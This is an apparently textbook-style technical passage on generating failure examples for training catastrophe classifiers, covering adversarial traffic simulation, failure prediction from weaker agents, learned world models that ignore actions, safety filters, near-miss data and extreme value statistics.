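As an agent becomes more competent, it fails less often in ordinary simulated runs, and the base-rate problem returns. Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of highway, among traffic modelled on recorded human driving, and the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. Their paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), describes a way to make the surrounding traffic more dangerous and still estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic.

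One way to produce crashes is to train a neural network to control the other vehicles and reward it for causing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because most driving is uneventful and few moments are informative. Feng and colleagues estimate whether each moment could lead to a crash within a short time, such as a second. They then delete the moments that could not from the training data and join up the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of keeping the moment when another driver runs a red light and dropping the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected.

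In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car. The deletions removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

In the full method, most vehicles still drive like people, and the network determines when one of them should make a hostile move. The car crashed in 0.32% of these runs, so producing 1,000 crashes takes about 310,000 runs instead of 6.3 billion.

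The raw crash rate is now far too high, so the researchers correct it by importance sampling. They multiply each crash by the probability of that run in normal traffic, divided by its probability in the hostile traffic. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on 1 in 10,000 normal runs, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. If the simulator makes someone cut in on half of all runs, 1,000 runs will produce about five crashes. Each has a weight of $0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated crash rate is

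$$\frac{5 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

This is the correct rate, since $0.0001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$, but normal traffic would have produced only one crash in a million runs. A classifier trained on the hostile runs without the weights would overestimate the danger of driving near other cars, because cars cut in all the time in those runs. The car would err on the side of safety, but it would brake too often.

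The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They estimated its crash rate to within about 30% after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each. They designed the method for testing cars and left its use in training to later work. Even so, it produces many crashes and near misses by a car that rarely has either, and these are the examples a classifier's training set lacks.

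### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent that almost never fails gives little indication of where to search for its failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses earlier versions of the same agent to guide the search. The two simulated tasks were driving a car around randomly generated tracks and keeping a humanoid robot standing from random starting poses. The typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Collecting enough of its falls to train a classifier would have taken much longer than training the agent.

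Early in training, however, the humanoid had fallen often, and the training program could record every fall. The researchers used these records to train a failure predictor $f(x, \theta)$, which estimates the probability that an agent will fail from the starting condition $x$. The input $\theta$ describes the agent, for instance by how far its training has progressed. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

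The table gives the median results for five agents on each task. Random testing here means running the agent from random starting conditions.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
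| Time to find a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Counting that time, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues explain why this can work by supposing that the true failure probability is a product,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

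where $g$ measures the difficulty of the starting condition and $h$ the weakness of the agent. Suppose an early humanoid falls from 40% of crouching starts and 4% of upright ones, and the finished humanoid is 10,000 times as reliable from both. The finished humanoid then falls from 0.004% of crouching starts and 0.0004% of upright ones. A predictor trained on the early humanoid will give probabilities that are far too high, but it will rank the starts correctly, and a search needs only the ranking. A team that wanted to use the predictor as a catastrophe classifier would have to set the threshold again for the stronger agent.

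The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. A beginner cliff robot might fall because it wobbles on narrow stretches of path, while the finished robot drives straight and fast and falls only when wet rock lengthens its stopping distance. A predictor trained on the beginner would send the search to the narrow stretches and rate a wide, wet bend as safe. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents.

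They have some evidence that the assumption held for their own agents. They also used the predictor to estimate failure rates, with the same kind of weighting that Feng and colleagues use, and the estimates settled quickly. If the finished agents had often failed from starts that the predictor rated as safe, those failures would have had enormous weights and made the estimates erratic. For driving, it took 750 episodes to get reliably within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000.

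A simpler alternative is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This often worked well, but one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell under others.

### Recent work on real robots

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use simulators without relying on them to match reality. *SLAC* (2025) does so because an accurate simulator requires detailed models of the robot and every object, followed by repeated adjustment until their physical properties match the real ones. It uses a rough simulator for the first stage of training, then trains the real robot on the task itself. *SPiDR* (2025) keeps the training in simulation but varies the physics and penalizes the agent for entering states where the variants predict different next states. Like the ensemble of Zhang and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the agent away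 from situations that the simulator may have got wrong.

*SafeLoop* (2026) combines a risk predictor, which monitors camera images of a robot at work, with a second component that determines when to return the robot to an earlier safe position. It trains the second component in simulation and uses it unchanged on real robot arms, but it fine-tunes the risk predictor, the part most like a catastrophe classifier, on labelled real images. Over three tasks, with 25 runs of each, the system reduced hazards by about 78% without reducing task success.

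*SafeFall* (2025) combines a predictor that detects when a humanoid robot is about to fall with a separate policy that softens the impact. On a real robot, the predictor raised no false alarms when people gave the robot pushes it could recover from. Switching to a controller with a different gait changed the robot's movements, so the researchers had to retrain the predictor, but the protective policy still worked. A classifier trained on one version of an agent may likewise be unreliable on another.

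### Failures that nobody put in the simulator

The main objection to all this work is that a simulator contains only the failures its designers imagined. Sadeghi and Levine's simulated hallways had no reflective doors, and their drone crashed into a real glass door that reflected the hallway.

Search methods partly solve this problem, because a simulator's developers don't have to imagine every combination of events. In the traffic simulations of Feng and colleagues, one vehicle cut in front of the car while a second changed lane and a third accelerated, boxing the car in. In another crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later the vehicle behind changed lane into it. The network found both sequences by trying different manoeuvres, without anyone scripting them.

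A search can vary only what the simulator represents. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, and their simulations concentrate on two, the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. They leave out the weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, so their search could not produce a skid on ice. Uesato and colleagues restrict their search further, to starting conditions from the agent's training distribution.

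Random variation sometimes helps a network handle things the simulator lacks. The drone flew up a staircase, although its training hallways had none, and steered around a chair that someone placed in its path. A staircase is solid and looks solid, so what the network had learned about walls and furniture still applied. The reflection in the door looked like open space, and varying the wallpaper in the simulator would not have corrected that mistake.

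A search can also find crashes that are possible only in the simulator, because it looks for whatever breaks the policy, and an error in the simulated physics may do that. Replaying a sample of the crashes in a second simulator would expose some of these errors. Any that remain will mostly cause false positives.

The search methods therefore answer the objection for unforeseen combinations of familiar things, but not for things missing from the simulator, which somebody has to notice and add. Sadeghi and Levine could discover the problem with glass doors by flying a drone into one, because a small drone does little damage when it crashes. They recommend combining simulated training with real data. If a system's first real crash would be a catastrophe, the real data have to come from events short of catastrophe.

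## Producing failures with a learned world model

A hand-built simulator leaves out whatever its developers did not think to add. Engineers can instead train a world model on recordings of the real system, so they don't have to write the physics themselves. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot pulling a tissue out of a box, which standard physics simulators cannot reproduce accurately. But recordings of a competent robot contain few failures, so the model may predict the outcomes of dangerous actions badly.

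### From recordings to an imagined fall

Each recorded step supplies a state, an action and the state that followed. Training adjusts the world model to reduce the difference between the next state it predicts and the recorded one. The predicted state may be a camera image or a latent state. To predict further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the model, so small errors can build up.

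Suppose the engineers of the cliff robot want an example of a fall. They take a recorded state 40 centimetres from the edge, replace the recorded command "brake" with "forward", and run the model for a few steps. If the predicted images show the robot falling, they label the action "dangerous" and add it to the classifier's training set. They can also skip the training set and score each proposed action by its predicted outcome, as the latent safety filters described earlier do.

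Both uses depend on the model correctly predicting the results of an action that nobody took. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), points out that a physics simulator can have explicit conditions under which it is valid, while a learned model relies on its training data and on generalizing from them. The survey also warns that a planner that picks actions by their predicted outcomes can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

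### One recorded action per situation

A model trained on the recordings may learn to ignore the action. Suppose a careful driver always brakes 40 centimetres from the edge. One model could learn that braking stops the robot there, and another that the robot always stops there, whatever the command. Both fit the recordings perfectly. But if the engineers replace "brake" with "forward", the second model still predicts a stop, and they add a fatal action to the classifier's training set with the label "safe".

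Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a general version of this. Let $f(x,a)$ be any predictor of success that uses both the situation $x$ and the action $a$, and suppose the recorded action in each situation is always $\pi(x)$. Then define a predictor that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

On every recorded example, $a = \pi(x)$, so $h$ and $f$ give the same answer, and the training data cannot distinguish between them. The proof doesn't show that a trained network will behave like $h$. According to the paper, a network may learn the effect of an action from related situations, and a policy with some randomness will not always take the same action in the same situation.

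Adding failures to the recordings does not necessarily help. If the robot has fallen only at one bend, the model can learn that the bend is dangerous and still ignore the robot's action. The model needs examples of two different actions from the same situation, one ending well and one badly. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. With the usual logarithmic loss, its best choice is 0.5, which gives a total loss of $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ for the pair. A predictor that uses the action and gives the good outcome a success probability of 0.95 and the bad one 0.05 has a total loss of about 0.10, so training pushes the model to use the action.

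### How existing models treat failing actions

Xu and colleagues tested four published models from two families, Ctrl-World and Cosmos Policy. Ctrl-World predicts video, while Cosmos Policy predicts future images and outputs the robot's next actions and a value, a score for how likely the task is to succeed. In one check, on a version of Cosmos Policy for a two-armed robot, they froze the recorded actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. Each edit changed the predicted value by less than 0.01. They did not run the edited actions, but a robot that holds still or performs its actions in reverse order is unlikely to do as well as one that follows the recording.

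Their main test used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, where they could run every action sequence and see whether it failed. They compared a successful sequence $a_i^+$ with a failing one $a_i^-$ from the same situation and averaged the difference in value $V$ over $N$ such pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-) \big].$$

On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the successful sequences averaged a value of 0.603 and the failing ones 0.601. The model gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5, a share the researchers call the model's optimism. Further training on the official data changed almost nothing, although 300 of its 2,000 records were failed attempts.

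### CureWM: altering successes and running the result

The proposed fix, CureWM, creates the missing pairs by altering successful demonstrations. It leaves the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, then introduces one of six mistakes: overshooting the object, letting it slip while carrying it, oscillating on contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. Each mistake comes in five severities.

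The program then runs every altered sequence and records the outcome, because a small mistake often does no harm. In the test data, early release caused failure in 21 of 56 runs at severity 0.4 and in 40 of 56 at full severity. The training set contained 242 failures and 580 runs that succeeded despite the mistake. Guardian, the failure detector in the previous section, was also trained on altered successes, but CureWM labels each run by its outcome.

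Finally, the researchers add both kinds of run to the official data and continue training the model as before, giving failed runs a target value of zero. The table compares the retrained model with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. CureWM's extra runs came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three task sets test whether the repair transfers. A false positive is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less.

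| Task set | Failures predicted to succeed (baseline → CureWM) | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 3% → 3% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

On LIBERO-Goal this is a large improvement, but the repaired model would still be a poor catastrophe classifier. At that threshold it passes about 146 of 484 failures (30%) as successes and raises about 450 false alarms on 1,196 successful runs. The 30% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38% and went as high as 43%. All but 53 of the test failures came from demonstrations that were already in the official data in their original, successful form. On those 53, the share predicted to succeed fell from 28% to 11%.

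The gains also varied with the type of mistake. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed at about 0.5 for oscillation on contact. For wrist tilts it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false positives almost doubled, from 35% to 68%. When the researchers left one type of mistake out of training, the model still improved somewhat on that type if it was weak grips or early releases. For wrist tilts, it improved slightly on one group of failures and got worse on another. A team therefore can't assume that a model trained on five types of mistake will detect a sixth.

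### Why lower scores are not better scores

Subtracting 0.4 from every value the original model produced on LIBERO-Goal would lower the average for failing sequences from 0.60 to 0.20 and almost eliminate optimism. AUROC would stay at 0.497 because the order of the sequences would not change, so the values would separate failures from successes no better than before.

On the long tasks, for example, the model predicted success for only 3% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones. A robot that blocked actions based on these predictions would rarely act.

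Xu and colleagues produced the same effect by labelling all the altered runs as failures, including the 580 that succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10%, lower than CureWM's 17%. But the average value of successful actions fell to 0.15, and the gap between successes and failures on the test data was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. A team that didn't run the altered sequences would make this labelling mistake without noticing, and the optimism score on its training data would look like progress.

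They also tested whether any kind of failure would work. They ran the original policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures, 62% of them on two tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number of failures per task, the same successful runs and the same length of training. The gap was 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's own failures and 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations. Training on the policy's own failures reduced optimism from 79% to 67%, but mostly because values fell for successes and failures alike.

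Part of that advantage probably exists because the test used the same six kinds of mistake as the altered demonstrations. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting point may not fully explain the advantage. Even so, the result fits the earlier proof, because none of the policy's failures began with exactly the same action as a successful run.

### Results on a real robot arm

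The team repeated the experiment with a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, which outputs video but no value, so they compared each predicted ending with recordings of the real success and the real failure, and counted it as success-like if it was closer to the success. After training on successful demonstrations from the scene, the model gave success-like predictions for 65 of 71 real failures.

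The researchers then trained it further on 90 failed runs, 24 altered runs that still succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. They trained a baseline on only the 31 ordinary successes. On 30 failures from new demonstrations, the baseline gave 27 success-like predictions, CureWM gave 10 and a second CureWM model gave 12. Some of this improvement could have come from the larger amount of data, since CureWM had more than four times as many training runs. Adding just the 24 altered successes to the baseline's training data did not reduce the number of success-like predictions.

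Three people who had not worked on the project watched predicted videos for 15 of the failing sequences. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of the 15 videos from the model before repair showed a success, and that none of the CureWM videos did. The image comparison had counted 13 and 6, so it ranked the two models in the same order but overcounted imagined successes. The comparison also needs a recording of how the action really ended, so it can test a world model but can't serve as a classifier on a working robot.

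Repairing the model on the cup task did not improve its predictions for picking up a cube, and training it on cube failures improved them only slightly.

Cosmos Policy uses the same network to control the robot, so training it on failures can also make the robot worse at its tasks. In a simulated kitchen, 5,000 steps of training on grasping failures reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. With 20,000 steps, it recovered to 26. On LIBERO, task success was almost unchanged. A team that only wants a catastrophe classifier can avoid this problem by keeping the repaired model separate from the policy.

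### Prophet's realistic failures

Zhang and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. They say their world model, Prophet, produced realistic failures, such as a gripper that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it, even though they fine-tuned it only on successful demonstrations. Prophet predicts video from a starting image and a sequence of actions. They first trained it on a large mixture of robot recordings, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot manipulation recordings.

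The evidence for this is a set of example videos. The numerical tests measure how closely predicted videos match real recordings of the same actions. Some compare the images directly, and others compare optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image from one frame to the next. Comparing optical flow helps because a sharp, realistic video can show the wrong movement. On a drawer-closing task, the rival model Genie-Envisioner beat Prophet on one of the three measures of image quality, but its average error in motion was about 40% larger.

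Neither kind of test measures how often Prophet predicts failure when an action fails. Xu and colleagues tested that directly, but on other models. The two findings are compatible, since a model can produce some convincing failures and still predict success for most failing actions. Prophet may also be better at predicting failure than those models, because its varied pretraining data may include many actions in similar situations. Counting how often Prophet predicts success on a few hundred failing actions would settle the question.

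Realistic examples are not enough to train a catastrophe classifier either. If a model correctly imagines 20 of 100 falls but turns the other 80 into safe stops, an engineer who labels what the videos show will add 80 false negatives to the training set. Human labeling would not catch these errors, because the videos do show safe stops.

For their LIBERO experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same actions in the simulator and in the world model, then training a success detector on the world model's images with the simulator's labels. They still describe the resulting rewards as noisy.

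### Two ways to add failures during training

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes failures in the world model's training from the start. Some come from a simulator, where adding noise to the controls, moving objects to random places and scripting errors produce a wide range of crude mistakes, such as knocking an object over. The rest come from versions of the policy saved partway through its own training, like the weaker agents of Uesato and colleagues. These failures tend to be closer to success, such as a grasp that just misses.

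The researchers then match each successful segment with the failed segment of the same task that looks most similar around the moment things go wrong. A second stage of training makes the model's predictions for the two more different. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell success from failure using only the model's predictions. On whole episodes it had never seen, the AUROC rose from 0.81 before the matching stage to 0.87 after it. The improvement was largest late in the task, where the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Early in the task it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, so the matching did not produce an earlier warning.

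WorldGuide uses the world model to train a robot policy and then discards the model, so the model never blocks an action. The policy's success rates still give some idea of what each ingredient contributes. On a set of two-armed simulated tasks with randomized scenes, the policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when the world model had trained on successes alone, 83.5% with failures added and 86.1% with the matching stage as well. The matching stage added more than the failures did, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found. On a real robot, with 60 recorded failures, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with 7 for each of two existing policies, but that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

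### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from failures that have already happened. The robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. Of the 80 recordings, 35 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop during the handover.

The method takes the robot's motion from a failed recording and inserts it into a successful one with a different reel or starting position. A world model fine-tuned on successes and failures generates the video that follows. The same motion can have a different result in a new scene, so the team labels each video by what it shows. They tried 108 combinations and kept 75 videos of failures, six of which showed a different failure from the intended one.

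They then trained one failure detector on the real recordings and another on the same recordings plus the 75 videos, and tested both on a separate session with the real robot.

| | Real data only | Real and generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Failure intervals detected | 28 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Average precision | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Failure-free episodes with a false alarm | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision measures how well the detector ranks moments of failure above all others, with 1 being perfect. The authors call the comparison preliminary. The test is small, people reviewed only some of its labels, and the team corrected labels after looking at false positives, which could favour one detector over the other. In a second test, with two detectors on each of three tasks, the generated videos raised accuracy in five of the six cases. The largest gain was from 84% to 97%, on the task of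 putting a can in a drawer.

These detectors flag a failure while it is happening, so a video of a falling reel is a good training example even if the reel would not really have fallen in that scene. A catastrophe classifier, however, has to predict what an action will lead to, so a wrong outcome in the video gives it a wrong label. FailureGen's videos are therefore safer for training classifiers that recognize failures, such as the one inside a latent safety filter, than for training classifiers that score actions.

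### Adjusting a safety filter to observed errors

The methods above try to improve the world model before anyone relies on it. Cao and Bansal accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, and make the filter more cautious when they detect an error in the model. Their method needs no failures beyond those used to train the original filter.

At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z$. A moment later, the robot's cameras show what really happened, and the program measures the distance between the predicted state and the observed one. It uses recent distances to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction. Instead of using the reachability value $V$ of the predicted state, the filter searches for the lowest value within that radius:

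$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.30 and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. With an accurate model, $q$ is small, so the lowest value nearby might be 0.27, and the robot continues. If the last few predictions were poor, $q$ grows, so the search may find a state with a value of 0.05, and the fallback policy takes over.

The program sets the radius so that about 20% of errors fall outside it. It keeps an allowance for these misses, which it lowers by 0.04 after each miss and raises by 0.01 after each error inside the radius. These changes cancel out when one error in five is a miss. A lower allowance means a larger radius, up to a maximum that the researchers choose from earlier recordings. The filter starts at this maximum because it has no error data yet.

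The first test of the method used a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One of the rival filters relied on disagreement within an ensemble of models. None of the models had trained on the slippery zone, so their predictions were similar but wrong, and the car hit the obstacle. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the adjusted filter steered the car away in time.

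Cao and Bansal also replayed failed and successful throws on the real arm that tips a tomato into a bin. On familiar throws, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When camera images were delayed, the adjusted filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. In simulation, the adjusted filter's extra caution left more tasks unfinished under changed conditions, because the policy had not learned to resume after an interruption.

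The paper acknowledges that the adjustment is reactive, so a prediction has to go wrong before the filter can respond. The mathematical guarantee limits how often errors exceed the radius, but does not directly limit how often the robot fails. The adjustment is also a weak defence against a model that ignores actions. As long as the cliff robot brakes at every edge, such a model predicts each stop correctly and the radius stays small. When the policy first proposes "forward" at an edge, no recent error has enlarged the radius, and the next error the filter could observe would be the fall.

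### The failures these methods still need

Most of this work uses failures from runs in a simulator or on a real robot. The table gives the number of failed runs used for some of the main results.

| Work | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 242 (LIBERO-Goal) | 90 (cup) |
| Liu and colleagues | about 2,000 (LIBERO) | 60 |
| Santhosh and colleagues | none | 29 (reel) |
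| Cao and Bansal | 1,286 (vase) | 150 (tomato) |
| Zhang and colleagues (BRIDGE) | none | none in fine-tuning |

The real failures were dropped cups, dropped reels and tomatoes on the floor, which required little more than tidying up. Engineers whose failures are expensive can run the altered actions in a simulator, but then the labels are only as good as the simulated physics, and they lose the world model's advantage of not having to build a simulator. World models for language-model agents predict text such as the output of a command, and engineers can run those agents' altered actions in a disposable copy of the computer system.

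The cliff robot's engineers could also test the dangerous actions safely, for example by driving a cheap copy of the robot off a 20-centimetre step onto a mat. This would give them pairs of "forward" and "brake" from the same position, with real physics. It is uncertain whether a model trained on the step would predict a fall from a cliff, since Xu and colleagues could not get a repair to transfer from a cup to a cube.

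## Learning from near misses and precursor events

A robot that has never gone over a cliff may have skidded to a stop near the edge many times. Unlike crashes found by searching a simulator, these near misses happened to the real robot. They are more common than catastrophes, but how much more depends on the definition. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded about 3,100 American drivers over 33 million miles. According to *SynSHRP2* (2025), a data set derived from it, the recordings contain 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes, or fewer than four near-crashes per crash. Most of the crashes were minor. They occurred about 57 times per million miles, while US police recorded 3.29 crashes per million miles in 2022. Looser signs of danger, such as hard braking, can occur thousands of times per crash, but each one is weaker evidence.

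### From a close call to a training example

Suppose the cliff robot's engineers have a log of 100,000 decisions, in which they would expect 0.1 falls. They choose a sign of danger that they can compute from the log, such as the time the robot would take to reach the edge at its current speed and heading. They then collect the 300 moments when this time was below two seconds.

Next, they check whether short times to the edge are associated with falls. Their own log contains no falls, so they need evidence from elsewhere, such as accidents involving other robots. This step is easy to skip because training works without it, but the classifier will then learn to predict short times to the edge whether or not these tend to end in falls.

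Finally, the engineers label the events and train the classifier. The recorded action in a near miss is often the one that prevented the catastrophe. If the robot was heading for the edge and braked, the log pairs a dangerous state with a safe action, and a classifier trained to flag everything in a near miss would learn to block braking. The engineers should instead label "carry on" as dangerous in that state and "brake" as safe. The log doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had carried on, but they can usually predict the next second or two.

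### Time to collision

For road traffic, this calculation gives the time to collision, which is the time remaining until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. For a car approaching an obstacle in a straight line, it is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the two are not on a collision course, it is infinite.

A single time-to-collision threshold fails, as a fixed labelling window does, because faster cars need more warning. A car 10 m from a stationary obstacle at 5 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds, and so does a car 60 m away at 30 m/s. With the one-second reaction and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier example, the slow car stops in time but the fast car crashes.

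Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, instead propose measuring "evasive acceleration", the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep two road users from colliding. If the two cars above can only brake, it is $v^2/(2d)$, where $v$ is the speed and $d$ the distance. That gives 1.25 m/s² for the slow car and 7.5 m/s² for the fast one, which is more than its brakes can deliver.

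Time to collision can also reach its lowest value when the danger has almost passed. In one recorded merge, a driver slowed down to let another car through. Two extended versions of time to collision fell to 1.37 and 1.64 seconds when an evasive acceleration of 0.07 m/s² would have been enough to avoid a crash. Both then jumped to infinity as the cars left their collision course. Labels based on time to collision would therefore rate this merge as most dangerous when the conflict was nearly over.

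Cheng and colleagues compared the measures on 658 reconstructed real crashes and 44,180 conflicts that ended safely. For moments between 1.5 and 0.1 seconds before impact, evasive acceleration had an AUROC of 0.934, while the other measures ranged from 0.458 to 0.865. The researchers designed evasive acceleration themselves. The crashes and conflicts also came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect differences in recording. A warning 1.5 seconds before impact would be too late for the driver in the earlier braking example, whose point of no return came 2.25 seconds before the crash. In a separate test of timing, with each threshold set at the 99.5th percentile of values from ordinary traffic, evasive acceleration gave warnings 120% to 267% earlier than the measures based on time to collision.

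All these measures need accurate positions and speeds. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2023), in *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, tested three methods of tracking road users in video from a moving car. All three overcounted interactions and underestimated times to collision. One cause was that a tracker sometimes joined the paths of two road users, which produced movements that nobody had made. A team that searches camera recordings for near misses will therefore collect some false ones.

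### Do near misses track crashes?

Guo and colleagues studied whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes, using data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded about two million miles of driving in 100 instrumented cars. They proposed that near-crashes can do so if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly related. They found that the factors common in crashes were also common in near-crashes. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made their estimates more precise, but it also made the contributing factors look less risky than they did with crashes alone.

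Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested the second condition on a much larger scale. They used hard-braking events, which are moments when a car's deceleration exceeds a set threshold. The data came from cars using Google's navigation on Android Auto in September 2025, and the researchers compared them with ten years of police-reported crashes on the same stretches of road. In their model, the expected crash rate $\lambda$ on a road segment depends on the hard-braking rate $h$ through

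$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log h + \dots,$$

where the remaining terms account for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. The last row of the table follows from the coefficient $\beta_1$, if the logarithm of $h$ is the natural one.

| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Road segments | 65,518 | 100,102 |
| Crashes | 428,046 | 1,309,059 |
| Coefficient $\beta_1$ (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
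| Increase in crash rate when hard braking doubles | 17% | 1.4% |

Both coefficients are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that hard braking is a reliable proxy for crash risk. That is reasonable for Virginia, but in California the effect is so small that a road with ten times as much hard braking as another would have only about 5% more crashes, other things being equal. A sample of 100,000 segments can make even a very weak relationship statistically significant. The researchers suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap between the states, but do not test this.

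The number of hard-braking events per crash also varies with the type of road. Based on average rates, California has roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on local roads and about 600 on controlled-access highways. A classifier that treated every hard-braking event as equally serious would therefore overrate the danger of local roads relative to highways.

Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, so it provides data on much more of the road network. It can also identify extreme cases. On one short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers entering from another freeway cross the paths of drivers exiting to it. That stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

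The researchers compared one month of braking with ten years of crashes, so they could detect only the effects of things that change slowly, such as the layout of a junction. The correlation they found across roads supports using hard braking to find dangerous roads, but it is only indirect evidence that hard braking can identify dangerous moments, which a catastrophe classifier has to do.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

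Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often something will exceed every value on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any they have measured. Traffic researchers use it to estimate the chance of a crash at a junction where they have seen only near misses.

They divide their recordings into periods and take the shortest time to collision in each one. They then put a minus sign in front of it, so that a larger value is worse and a crash corresponds to zero. For example, a period whose closest call was 1.4 seconds contributes the value −1.4. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values from many long periods approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

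$$P(X \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The location $\mu$ is roughly the typical worst value in a period, and the scale $\sigma$ measures how much that value varies between periods. The shape $\xi$ controls how quickly extreme values become rare. If $\xi$ is negative, values have an upper limit. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\}$, and values have no upper limit.

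Suppose the researchers estimate a location of −2 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds. A crash is then $(0 - (-2))/0.4 = 5$ scale units above the location. With a shape of zero, the probability of a crash in one period is

$$1 - \exp(-e^{-5}) \approx 0.0067.$$

With a shape of −0.1, the term $e^{-5}$ becomes $(1 - 0.5)^{10}$, so the term and the crash probability are both about 0.001. With a shape of −0.2, the limit is exactly zero, and the probability of reaching it is also zero.

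| Worst event in a period | Shape 0 | Shape −0.1 | Shape −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 1.5 s | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Time to collision below 1 s | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Crash | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0 |

If each period is an hour, the first model implies a crash about every six days of continuous traffic, the second about every six weeks, and the third never. Yet 100 hours of recordings would barely distinguish between the models, which predict about eight, five and three hours with a time to collision below one second. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. A small error in the fitted shape can therefore change the predicted crash rate from frequent to zero.

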